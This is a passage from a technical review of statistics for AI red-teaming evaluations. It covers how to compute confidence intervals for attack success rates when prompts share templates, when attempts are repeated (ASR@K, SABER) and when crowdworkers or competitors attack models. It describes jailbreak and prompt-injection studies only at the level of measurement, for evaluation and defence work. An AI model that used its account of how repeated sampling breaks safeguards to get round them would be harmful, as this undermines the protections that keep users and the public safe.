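| 7 | 2 | 1 | 14/28 = 0.500 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 15/30 = 0.500 |
| Total | 30 | 15 | 15/30 = 0.500 (all families) |

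The old model's success rate is 30/80 and the new model's is 15/80. Both models received the same prompts, so the 80s cancel and the relative rate is 15/30, or 0.50. The squared deviations of the eight leave-one-out ratios from their mean sum to 0.0170. Multiplying by 7/8 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.122.

Treating prompt families instead of individual prompts as the independent units raises the standard error of each model's own rate, from 0.054 to 0.090 for the old model and from 0.044 to 0.064 for the new one. But sharing prompts makes the comparison between the models more certain. The paired jackknife, which accounts for the sharing, gives a standard error of 0.122 for the relative rate. Combining the two larger standard errors as though the models had faced different prompts would give 0.21, and ignoring both the families and the pairing would give 0.137.

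Pairing changes the conclusion. The paired interval for the relative rate, computed on the log scale with a t multiplier for eight families, is 0.28 to 0.89, so the new model appears to be safer against prompts like these. With the unpaired standard error and the same multiplier, the interval would be 0.19 to 1.34, which includes 1 and so would leave open whether the new model is safer.

The jackknife accounts for covariance without calculating it explicitly. Leaving out family 1 removes many successes from both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio changes less than either total does. If developers had patched the two models against different families, successes on one model might coincide with failures on the other, and pairing would widen the interval instead of narrowing it. The analyst should still use a paired analysis because the data are paired.

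### What evaluators had adopted by 2026

By 2026, resampling by test case had become common in security benchmarks. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether tampering with how an AI agent forms long-term memory leads it to choose the wrong action. A query is eligible only if the agent answers it correctly both with no memory and with an untampered one. The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of eligible queries, so both totals are random. Because some test cases have several queries, the bootstrap resamples whole cases 10,000 times and recomputes the ratio from the eligible queries in each resample.

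Comparing models is harder because each has its own set of eligible queries, and Pan and colleagues warn that their rates do not rank the models on a common task. The relative rate depends on two numerators and two denominators, and a paired jackknife or bootstrap must recompute all four totals each time it leaves out or draws a case. This gives the right variance for the two rates as defined, but the models are still evaluated on different sets of queries.

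*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) uses paired resampling to compare attacks on agents with a long history and agents with a fresh start. It resamples attack targets, keeping both conditions for each target together. For GPT-4.1, the long history raised the attack success rate by 27.9 percentage points, with an interval of 23.6 to 32.0. No attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded under either condition, so the paper rightly gives no interval for it.

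*Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests models as defenders against social engineering, has 20 families of scenarios. Its bootstrap resamples whole families with all their variants and uses the same draw for every model, which preserves the pairing. For metrics whose denominator can be zero, it drops the resamples where that happens. This is reasonable if such resamples are rare, but if there are many, the remaining ones represent only repetitions of the study in which the metric can be computed.

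*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that reads a table with one row per question and model and can bootstrap whole clusters. Its paired permutation test flips the sign of each question's difference at random, which assumes that the questions are independent. For clustered questions, the analyst should flip the signs of all the differences in a cluster together, as *DMV-Bench* does with its chains.

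Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, offers clustered standard errors as an option. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, its default interval uses a t multiplier based on the number of clusters, and its Wilson interval uses an effective sample size. The user has to specify the variable that defines the clusters. The documentation's example clusters questions by subject category, which would be a poor choice for most benchmarks. Subjects are not random draws, because a new version of a science test would have new questions in the same few subjects. A handful of subjects would also give a very unreliable standard error.

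### Many models on one question set

Comparing several models on a leaderboard raises the chance of finding at least one false difference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing each of the six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19.2% of simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4.2%.

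Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 0.016 to 0.013. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction, and three did afterwards. Mandujano Reyes also fitted a mixed-effects model under the assumption that each subject area is equally hard for every language model, so subject effects cancel from every comparison. Clustered differences are a better choice when an analyst suspects that some subjects or passages favour one model.

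Chandrahas reanalysed a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, an earlier test with 14,042 questions. After a correction for comparing all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. Only total scores were public, so the tests had to be unpaired. Chandrahas argues that a paired analysis could only reduce the number of insignificant gaps, which would be true if the questions were independent. If correlation between questions produced a design effect of 2, GPT-4's 1.5-point lead over Llama 3 70B would fall from 3.5 standard errors to 2.4 and, in an unpaired analysis, would no longer be significant after the correction.

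### Near-duplicate prompts and shared templates

Clustering by prompt assumes that different prompts are independent. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for harmful uses of a chatbot's long-term memory, resamples prompts with all their responses and explicitly assumes that the prompts were generated independently. Many benchmarks would violate this assumption because their authors, or the language models they used, wrote many prompts from a few templates.

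In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. Suppose a benchmark has 500 prompts from 20 such templates, and 10% of attacks succeed. Leaving out one prompt at a time would give a standard error of about 0.013, while leaving out one template at a time would give about 0.025.

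The problem is harder to see when no attack succeeds. Zero successes on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, would put a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the success rate if the prompts were independent. With a design effect of 3.4, the limit would be roughly 1.9%. But when every outcome is the same, the data contain no information about the correlation, so the analyst has to take a value from another source. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model and advises against using an effective sample size in the Clopper–Pearson formula because it is generally not a whole number, though the Korn–Graubard interval already avoids that problem. Both methods are weak because they depend on a correlation taken from other data.

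Kaur also found that prompts in AdvBench and a second benchmark, HarmBench, were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to real users' queries. This is a warning sign that trials may be correlated, but it isn't an estimate of ρ. Any set of harmful requests will share vocabulary that ordinary queries lack, and two similar prompts can still get different responses.

The record of how the prompts were created is a better guide to clustering. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one cluster. One of its test sets had 195 prompt identifiers but only 75 distinct prompts after the authors grouped the paraphrases. If paraphrases always gave identical results, treating the 195 as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of √(195/75), or about 1.6.

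In MemForm, a language model wrote the scenarios, and 235 passed the checks. A program turned these into 1,016 test cases covering five types of attack, an average of about 203 per type, so each scenario probably contributes at most one case to most types. Resampling cases should therefore work well for a single type. It is more doubtful for averages over all five types, because the same scenarios appear in several types.

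The published intervals ignore the correlation between cases built from the same scenario. In one set of multiple-choice results, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate averaged over the five types is 36.7%, with an interval of 33.9% to 39.6%, or about 2.85 points either side. Combining the intervals for the five types as if they were independent gives nearly the same margin, 2.8 points. If shared scenarios produced a correlation of 0.3 between the five rates, the interval should be about one and a half times as wide. Pan and colleagues could check whether it should be wider by resampling scenarios, keeping all the cases built from each scenario together.

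Attempts nest within prompts and prompts within templates, as sessions nest within people, so the analyst should again leave out the largest group that a repeat of the study would redraw. If the template labels are missing, grouping prompts by text similarity is a rough substitute. The standard error is worth computing at both levels, because a large increase from prompts to templates shows that prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. If there are only a few templates, a small increase does not rule this out, because the estimate is too noisy.

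Even the template may be too small a unit, because one language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, wrote all of MemForm's scenarios, and the whole set may share its patterns. The benchmark includes only one writer, so its sample size is one for any claim about scenarios by other writers.

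## Repeated attempts at the same prompts

A language model usually samples its responses at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on the next try. Repeating a prompt takes much less work than writing a new one, and many teams make dozens of attempts at each. The repeats soon add very little precision to an average success rate, but they are essential for estimating how often a persistent attacker would succeed, which requires different estimators.

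### Variance between prompts and within them

The variance formula given earlier for people who each contribute several texts also applies to prompts and attempts. With n randomly drawn prompts and K attempts at each, the variance of the overall rate is

B/n + W/(nK),

where B is the variance of the underlying rates between prompts, and W is the average variance of a single attempt around its prompt's rate. Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while adding attempts shrinks only the second.

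Miller considers a test whose prompts have success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between prompts, B, is then 1/12 and the average variance within a prompt, W, is 1/6, so making K attempts per prompt instead of one multiplies the variance of the mean score by (1 + 2/K)/3.

| Attempts per prompt | Variance remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 40% |
| No limit | 33% |

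A second attempt at each prompt removes a third of the single-attempt variance, and all later attempts together can remove at most another third of it. With ten attempts per prompt, treating all the answers as independent would make the standard error half as large as it should be.

Some teams try to remove the within-prompt variance by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's responses are. Miller advises against this. At a temperature of zero, a model almost always gives its most likely answer, so on a true-or-false test a prompt with a 60% success rate moves to 100% and one with a 40% rate moves to 0%. W disappears, but B triples to 1/4, which is the total variance of a single attempt at the original temperature, so the team gains no precision. It has also measured a differently configured system.

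If an attempt at a new prompt uses no more of the budget than a repeated attempt, the best design for estimating an average rate is one attempt at each of as many prompts as possible. If adding a prompt uses as much of the budget as c attempts, the variance for a given budget is lowest near K = √(cW/B) attempts per prompt. In Miller's example, c = 50 justifies ten attempts per prompt. This advice applies to claims about prompts beyond those in the test. If a claim covers only the prompts in the test, the B/n term drops out and every additional attempt reduces the variance.

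### Three runs of each Cybench challenge

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested AI agents on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges from security competitions. Each agent attempted every challenge three times, for a total of 117 runs. The confidence intervals come from a bootstrap that draws whole challenges and keeps all three runs of each. The naive intervals in the table instead apply the binomial formula to the individual runs. (DeepSeek v4 Pro has 114 runs.)

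| Model | Success rate | Naive 95% interval | Challenge bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 89.7% to 98.3% | 87.2% to 99.2% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.3% | 80.1% to 92.6% | 76.9% to 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 66.4% to 82.3% | 61.5% to 86.3% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 34.8% to 53.0% | 29.8% to 57.9% |

The bootstrap intervals are 1.4 to 1.6 times as wide as the naive ones, which implies design effects between 2.0 and 2.5. With three runs per challenge, the design effect has a maximum of 3, which it would reach if all three runs always gave the same result. An agent's 117 runs are therefore equivalent to 48 to 60 independent runs. For Claude Opus 4.8, the implied correlation between runs of the same challenge is 0.73, so even an unlimited number of runs per challenge would raise the effective sample size only from 48 to about 54, and any further gain in precision would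 require more challenges.

With 39 challenges, a percentile interval is still about 5% too short. Comparisons between models benefit from pairing, as on other benchmarks. The intervals for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4 Flash overlap, but when the bootstrap draws the same challenges for both, GPT-5.5's lead of 7.7 points has an interval of 1.7 to 15.4.

Neither kind of interval includes variation that affects every run at once. In early July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% of its 117 Cybench runs and refused 106 of them. About two weeks later, after the evaluators' account passed an OpenAI verification check, it solved 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other conditions may also have changed between the dates. Three runs on one day from one account could not have revealed a difference this large.

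### When one success is enough

An attacker who can retry may need only one success. ASR@K, known as pass@k in coding benchmarks, is the share of prompts for which at least one of K attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and a prompt's success rate is p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

The average of this quantity over prompts depends on both the mean of the success rates and how they vary. The three invented prompt sets below all have a mean success rate of 0.02 per query. In the middle set, the rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.4 and 19.6, so most are close to zero and a few are much higher.

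| K | Every prompt at 2% | Beta-distributed rates | One prompt in ten at 20%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.10 |

ASR@50 is 0.64 if every prompt is slightly vulnerable, and 0.10 if one prompt in ten is very vulnerable and the others never fail. For a given mean, ASR@K is highest when all prompts have the same rate, because fewer successes are repeats on prompts the attacker has already broken. Differences between prompts also make the success rate per query less precise. With 50 attempts at each of 100 prompts, its standard error is about 0.002 when every prompt is slightly vulnerable and 0.006 when only one in ten is vulnerable.

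Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They drew 49 responses from each of two Llama 2 chat models for every combination of 100 harmful prompts and 49 decoding settings, which control how a model picks its next word. This gave 240,100 responses per model. The one-shot success rate stayed near 0.2 at most settings and changed appreciably only at the highest temperatures, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on any one try, but more of them went from a success rate of practically zero to a small positive one, which can make at least one success likely over 49 tries.

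Chouldechova and colleagues ran the experiment because Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.89 for one attack method and 0.31 for a rival. For the first figure, a prompt counted as a success if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the second was based on one response per prompt. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. In a further test on 160 prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified prompt 50 times at a high temperature and reached a success rate of 0.83. The best of 17 published attack methods had scored 0.88 on the same model with a similar number of tries, though with a different judge. With 160 prompts, the 0.83 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.77 to 0.89.

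Judging errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose no response is harmful, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of them at random. ASR@50 would then be about 40%, and no standard error would account for this bias. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested the opposite rule, which counts a success only if every one of k evaluations returns a harmful verdict. Raising k from one to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so random verdicts had caused it. Their test set had only ten prompts, so the exact figures are rough.

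### Estimating ASR@K without bias

Suppose c of a team's m attempts at a prompt succeeded, and the team wants to estimate ASR@K for some K no larger than m. The plug-in estimate, 1 − (1 − c/m)^K, uses the observed success rate c/m in place of the true rate. It is too low on average because the formula is concave, so an observed rate that is too low by chance reduces the estimate by more than an equally large error upward raises it. For a prompt with a true rate of 0.2, the true ASR@5 is 0.67, but the plug-in estimate from ten attempts averages 0.59.

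In 2021 Chen and colleagues introduced an unbiased alternative for coding benchmarks:

1 − C(m − c, K) / C(m, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of K attempts that contain only failures. With two successes in ten attempts, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

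*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) gives a short proof that the estimator is unbiased. The attempts in any given group of K all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the expected share of groups in which every attempt fails is also (1 − p)^K. The proof requires that attempts be independent and that their number be fixed in advance, so it does not apply when a team stops at its first success.

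An estimate for a single prompt can still be very noisy. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives the estimate's exact standard error, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives its full distribution. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends making 2K to 4K attempts. For large K, the worst-case standard error for one prompt is 0.50 with K attempts, 0.32 with 2K and 0.22 with 4K. Averaging over 100 prompts divides these figures by ten.

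That recommendation deals only with noise within prompts. For a claim about new prompts, the team can compute one estimate per prompt and take the ordinary standard error of their mean, which includes variance both within and between prompts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* does the equivalent for one-shot success rates by bootstrapping whole tasks.

### Leaving out attempts and leaving out prompts

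When K equals m, the unbiased estimate is simply 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. This is the maximum of the outcomes, and leaving out single attempts fails badly for it. Take one prompt with a true rate of 2% and 50 attempts. The jackknife has only three possible results:

- With no successes, every leave-one-out value is 0, so the estimated standard error is zero.
- With two or more successes, every leave-one-out value is 1, and the estimated standard error is again zero.
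- With exactly one success, leaving it out changes the value from 1 to 0, and the estimated standard error is 0.98.

The true standard error is 0.48, based on a variance formula in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) that reduces to (1 − p)^m − (1 − p)^(2m) when K = m. The jackknife would give a standard error of zero in 63% of studies and about twice the true value in the rest. Its bias correction is no better, since with exactly one success it gives a probability of 1.98.

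The maximum is not smooth enough for the jackknife, since removing one attempt either leaves it unchanged or switches it from success to failure. Bootstrapping the attempts doesn't help either, because a prompt with no successes has none in any resample. The unbiased estimator is smoother when m is much larger than K, because each attempt then has little effect on the estimate. In that case, leaving out attempts can give a reasonable standard error for a single prompt.

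Leaving out whole prompts works even when K = m. The statistic is an average over prompts, so removing one prompt from 100 changes it by at most about 0.01. If 40 of 100 prompts have at least one success in 50 attempts, the prompt jackknife gives a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/99), or 0.049. If the prompts come from shared templates, the jackknife should again leave out one whole template at a time.

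### Predicting more attempts than the team made

The unbiased estimator does not exist when K exceeds m, because no group of K attempts can be drawn from m. A prompt with a success rate of 0.001 has a 90% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, so it is hard to distinguish from a prompt that can never succeed. Over 1,000 attempts, however, it has a 63% chance of at least one success. Any estimate of ASR@1000 from 100 attempts therefore has to assume something about how many prompts of each kind there are.

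Analysts usually assume that success rates follow a beta distribution, which they fit to the counts with the beta-binomial model. Kazdan and colleagues compared this approach with the older practice of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the success rate and the number of attempts. On data with 10,000 attempts per problem, the straight line often predicted success rates above 100%, while the beta-binomial predictions were the most accurate. Tironi and colleagues use mixtures of up to four beta distributions. They still recommend the unbiased estimator whenever a team has made at least K attempts, because it was more accurate than their model in all six of their comparisons.

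Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the beta model to attacks and call their method SABER. Its main formula starts from the observed ASR@m:

ASR@K ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@m) × (m/K)^α.

Here α is the first parameter of the fitted beta distribution, and it is small when many prompts have rates close to zero. At α = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the share of prompts that remain unbroken.

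SABER was tested on 159 harmful prompts with 12 combinations of attack method, target model and judge. The true figures were established from 10,000 attempts per prompt. From 100 attempts per prompt, SABER predicted ASR@1000 with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline.

This is a good result, but the baseline was weak because the plug-in estimate treats every prompt with no successes in 100 attempts as one that never succeeds. Six of the 12 true values were also above 97%, which left little room for a large error. SABER's largest error was 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true value was 88.6%. Its predictions were too low in nine of the 12 cases, and underestimating is the less safe error for a risk estimate.

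How the budget was divided between prompts and attempts had little effect on the error. With about 8,000 attempts in total, the mean error was 2.27 points for 40 prompts with 200 attempts each and 2.15 points for 159 prompts with 50 each. Unlike an average success rate, this kind of prediction requires more than one attempt per prompt, because single attempts contain no information about how much the rates vary between prompts.

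### What SABER's intervals leave out

Feng and colleagues also provide a confidence interval, but report no test of its coverage. The interval allows for error in α but treats the observed ASR@m as exact. Suppose a team observes an ASR@100 of 0.60 on 159 prompts and estimates α as 0.30, with a standard error of 0.03. The predicted ASR@1000 is 0.80, with an interval of 0.77 to 0.82. But another sample of 159 prompts would give a different ASR@100, and that error alone would add about 0.04 on either side of the prediction, which is more than the error in α adds.

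The assumption about near-zero rates matters more. A beta distribution allows rates arbitrarily close to zero but gives no probability to zero itself, so the model implies that every prompt eventually succeeds. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts may be unbreakable and describe an extension that gives a fixed share of prompts a rate of exactly zero, but their main results and interval do not use it. The basic beta model passed their goodness-of-fit tests in nine of the 12 cases, and they attribute the other three to borderline results or to too many prompts with rates near 0 or 1. Even a pass is weak evidence about how well the model fits rates far below 1%, which 100 attempts can hardly detect.

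In an invented example, a team makes 100 attempts at each of 100 prompts. Ten prompts have 20 successes each, and the other 90 have none. The fitted α is about 0.024, and SABER's formula predicts an ASR@10,000 of 0.19, with an interval of about 0.13 to 0.25. If the 90 prompts are truly unbreakable, the true value is 0.10. If each has a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the true value is 0.67, and the team still had a 41% chance of seeing no successes in the 9,000 attempts at those prompts. The interval contains neither value. This example extrapolates a hundredfold, much further than the tenfold extrapolation in SABER's main test, but real attackers may well make 10,000 attempts.

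A team can instead calculate a range without assuming how success rates are distributed across the 90 prompts. The lower end is calculated as if none of them can be broken. The upper end is calculated as if they all have the same success rate, because that gives the highest ASR@K for a given average. With zero successes in 9,000 attempts, the 95% upper limit on that average is about 3/9,000. For these 100 prompts, ASR@10,000 could therefore be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.97.

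More attempts at the prompts that have not yet succeeded would narrow this range. Kazdan and colleagues recommend a similar strategy, in which each new attempt goes to one of the prompts with the fewest successes so far. A team that does this should not report total successes divided by total queries, because the hardest prompts would account for most of the queries. In the invented log, another 1,000 failed attempts at each of the 90 prompts would lower the upper end of the range from 0.97 to about a third.

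## Crowdworker red teaming: attempts that share a person and a session

A person's success rate, unlike a prompt's, may change from one attempt to the next as they learn or copy others. People also differ in skill and decide for themselves when to stop. All of this affects how much a success rate would change if a team recruited new attackers.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic dataset in which 324 crowdworkers in the United States held open-ended conversations with AI assistants and tried to elicit harmful replies. The workers made 38,961 attacks on 12 models (three sizes, each with four approaches to safety). Each attack was a whole conversation, usually one to four turns long, and the attacker rated its success from 0 to 4. By these ratings, about 35% of attacks succeeded, a rate per conversation, not per query.

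### How many equal workers the data are worth

About 50 workers made about 80% of the attacks, an average of roughly 620 each. The other 274 averaged 28 each. The overall success rate therefore depends mostly on those 50 workers, and is less precise than you would expect from a sample of 324 people.

Suppose a worker makes n of the N attacks, and workers' own success rates vary around a common mean with variance τ². If differences between workers dominate, the variance of the overall rate is τ² × Σ(n/N)², where Σ runs over workers. With G workers who all made the same number of attacks, it would be τ²/G. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of equal clusters:

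G* = (Σn)² / Σn².

For the eight-session log, G* is 200²/6,400, or 6.25. For the 2022 dataset, the published shares give an upper limit. If the 50 prolific workers all made the same number of attacks, and so did the other 274, then

1/G* = 0.8²/50 + 0.2²/274 = 0.0129,

and G* is about 77. Any inequality within either group would raise Σn² and lower G*.

Averaged over attacks, the number of attacks made by the same worker is N/G*, which is at least 505. With 505 attacks and an intracluster correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be about 51, and the 38,961 attacks would give the same precision as about 760 independent ones. The 95% margin around the 35% success rate would be 3.4 percentage points instead of 0.5.

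### How the 2022 study handled differences in skill

Ganguli and colleagues fitted a random-intercept model, which gives each worker a personal level of effectiveness and adjusts for the target model, the harmfulness of the worker's stated plan and the platform that supplied the worker. A chart shows each worker's estimated effectiveness with a 95% interval, and some workers were clearly much better than others. The paper doesn't give the variance between workers as a number, so readers can't use it to calculate the correlation between attempts by the same worker. The main comparisons between models still held after the adjustment.

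This check addresses the worry that better attackers happened to face particular models. It measures uncertainty less completely, because a random intercept assumes that a skilled worker has the same advantage against every model. If some workers are good only against certain models, a new group of workers would change the comparisons by more than the random-intercept model implies. Leaving out one worker at a time and recomputing the difference between two models would account for variation in both workers' overall skill and their skill against particular models.

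Self-rating is another source of correlation, because a lenient worker will report too many successes in every conversation. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with one another and with the attacker was low. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 for a simple success-or-failure verdict. Leaving out whole workers includes variation in leniency in the standard error, but can't separate it from variation in skill.

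### Why a few prolific people weaken the jackknife

Here the cluster jackknife leaves out one person with all their attempts. As with the 50 unequal sessions described earlier, its variance estimate is roughly right on average but noisy when a few people make most of the attempts. When differences between people dominate, the estimate's approximate degrees of freedom are

(Σn²)² / Σn⁴.

For the 2022 dataset, this is about 51 if the 50 prolific workers contributed equally, and lower if a few of them contributed much more than the rest. With 51 degrees of freedom, the t multiplier is 2.01, so the loss is small.

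*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, an online platform with 30 language-model hacking challenges. The median user made 18 attempts, and the most active made 37,698, or 18% of the total. That one user limits G* to about 32. If all the other users had made equal numbers of attempts, 99% of the variance would come from the most active user, so the degrees of freedom would be about 1 and the t multiplier would be 12.7.

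The real counts are more uneven than that, so several other heavy users would also contribute to the variance estimate. Even so, if the most active user's success rate happened to be close to everyone else's, the jackknife would give a small standard error, even though a different heavy user might have produced a very different overall rate.

A team can prevent this by giving everyone the same query budget. After collecting the data, it can instead randomly sample up to, say, 100 attempts per person, or average people's own success rates. Either adjustment changes the estimand, so the team should report the result alongside the ordinary ratio of totals.

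### What competitions report

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts, so G* is at most 64. The researchers warn that a few skilled participants disproportionately influence the results.

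Its confidence intervals don't reflect that warning. The success rate for agents that use software tools is 4.82%, with an interval of 4.68% to 4.96%, which implies about 90,000 independent attempts. The intervals for all three types of agent together imply more than 200,000 independent attempts, so the calculation evidently treats every attempt as independent. If the attempts on tool-using agents were as concentrated as the whole dataset, a correlation of just 0.01 would produce a design effect of about 15 and widen the interval to roughly 4.3% to 5.4%.

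Other competitions avoid part of the problem by counting something larger than an attempt. *LLMail-Inject*, a contest to manipulate an AI email assistant, received 370,724 submissions from 292 teams in its main phase. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) argue that the success rate per submission partly measures where teams chose to spend their effort, since a team might work on one level for a long time and then reuse its solution elsewhere. They instead report what share of the teams that attempted a level eventually solved it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers a contest with almost 2,000 participants and about 1.8 million attempts, divides successes by user sessions.

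| Competition | Successes per attempt | Rate for a larger unit |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 3.2% | 12.8% of attempts that participants submitted for judging |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 3.4% | 12.7% of user sessions |
| Mulla and colleagues | 2.0% | 48.8% of pairs of a user and a challenge |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues, main phase | 0.8% | 17% to 60% of teams, depending on the defence (level 4, GPT-4o-mini) |

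Grouping attempts into larger units doesn't guarantee that the units are independent. Crucible users attempted four challenges each on average, so the pairs in the table are clustered by user. Gandalf, a game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password, had 36,286 sessions from 15,448 players in one randomized experiment. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) counts each session once and assumes that sessions are independent. This is reasonable for any single defence, because a player normally has only one session against it, but doubtful for an average over defences or a comparison between two of them, because some players have sessions against more than one defence.

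### Stopping at the first success

A Gandalf session ends when the player enters the right password or gives up. The earlier figures of 26% and 10% for sessions that always end at their first success follow from a short calculation. Suppose that every query succeeds independently with probability p. A session lasts n queries with probability p(1 − p)^(n−1), and its own success rate is then 1/n. The expected mean of the session rates is

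Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1)/n = [p/(1 − p)] × Σ (1 − p)^n/n = −p ln p/(1 − p),

where the last step uses the series Σ qⁿ/n = −ln(1 − q). At p = 0.1, this is 0.1 × 2.303/0.9, or 0.256.

The ratio of totals, by contrast, tends to p, or 0.1, because G sessions contain exactly G successes and last 1/p queries on average. Its small upward bias disappears if the analyst subtracts one from both totals. Ten sessions totaling 100 queries would then give 9/99, or 0.091, instead of 0.100. This correction is exact only if every session ends at its first success and p never varies.

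Stopping at success does not by itself make the usual standard error too small. A session of n queries has a residual of 1 − pn, whose variance is 1 − p, so the delta method gives a variance of p²(1 − p)/G for the ratio. The binomial formula with G/p queries gives the same variance. The design effect rises above 1 when p differs between people.

Differences between people also change what the ratio of totals estimates. Suppose half of all attackers succeed on 20% of queries and half on 5%, so the average attacker's success rate is 12.5%. The stronger attackers need 5 queries per success on average, and the weaker ones need 20. If each attacker runs one session, the ratio of totals tends to 2/25, or 8%, because the weaker attackers send most of the queries.

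### Budgets and people who give up

Most studies also limit the length of a session. The table shows the values that the two averages approach when a session ends at its first success or at a query limit, whichever comes first.

| Query limit | Everyone at 0.10: ratio of totals | Everyone at 0.10: mean of session rates | Half at 0.20, half at 0.05: ratio of totals | Half at 0.20, half at 0.05: mean of session rates |
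|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.235 | 0.104 | 0.263 |
| None | 0.100 | 0.256 | 0.080 | 0.280 |

When everyone has the same constant success rate p, the limit has no effect on the ratio of totals. By Wald's identity, the expected number of successes equals p times the expected number of queries for any stopping rule based only on past outcomes. Quitting after a run of failures is such a rule, so discouragement alone has no effect on the ratio either.

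When people differ in skill, the query limit affects the ratio. Two teams could recruit from the same population, test the same model and report 0.104 and 0.080 because only one of them set a limit of 10 queries. Discouragement can instead push the ratio above the population's average rate of 0.125. If the weaker attackers give up after 10 queries and the stronger ones carry on to 40 regardless of success, the ratio of totals tends to 8.5/50, or 0.17. These figures differ because the number of queries is related to skill, which is the informative cluster size described earlier.

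Comparing the ratio of totals with the mean of session rates is a poor test for this problem, because stopping at success makes the two differ even when everyone is equally skilled. A better check is the success rate on each person's first query, which no stopping rule can affect. It is 0.125 in every version of the example with mixed skill. But this check discards most of the data and measures attackers before they have practiced.

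A time limit also makes the number of attempts random. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 participants had 45 minutes each, and one stopped ten minutes early. They made 82 attempts, and 52 succeeded. Attempts took from 1 to 26 turns, so people who made short attempts could contribute more to the denominator. The jackknife over people accounts for the random denominator, but the success rate still describes attackers working under that time limit.

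Giving up also distorts estimates of the effort an attack requires. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that teams made an average of 89 submissions before first beating a text classifier and 506 before first beating a language-model judge. These averages leave out teams that never succeeded. With p = 0.1 and a limit of 10 queries, successful sessions last only 4.6 queries on average, although the true average is 10 queries per success. Dividing all queries, including those from failed sessions, by the number of successes gives the correct average. Fewer teams beat the judge than the classifier, so the omission probably distorts the judge's average more.

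### Learning within a session

People's success rates often change during a session. An attacker may find an approach that works for a while, exhaust it and start looking for another. Queries close together then tend to have more similar outcomes than queries far apart. Leaving out all of a person's queries at once accounts for any such pattern without the analyst having to model it, as long as there are enough people.

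A team with only one attacker has no such option. If one contractor sends 1,000 queries, and the claim is about that contractor's long-run success rate, the team can use a block jackknife:

1. Keep the queries in time order and cut them into B consecutive blocks of equal length.
2. Leave out one block at a time and recompute the success rate from the rest.
3. Put the B results into the jackknife variance formula, with B in place of the number of sessions, and use a t multiplier with B − 1 degrees of freedom.

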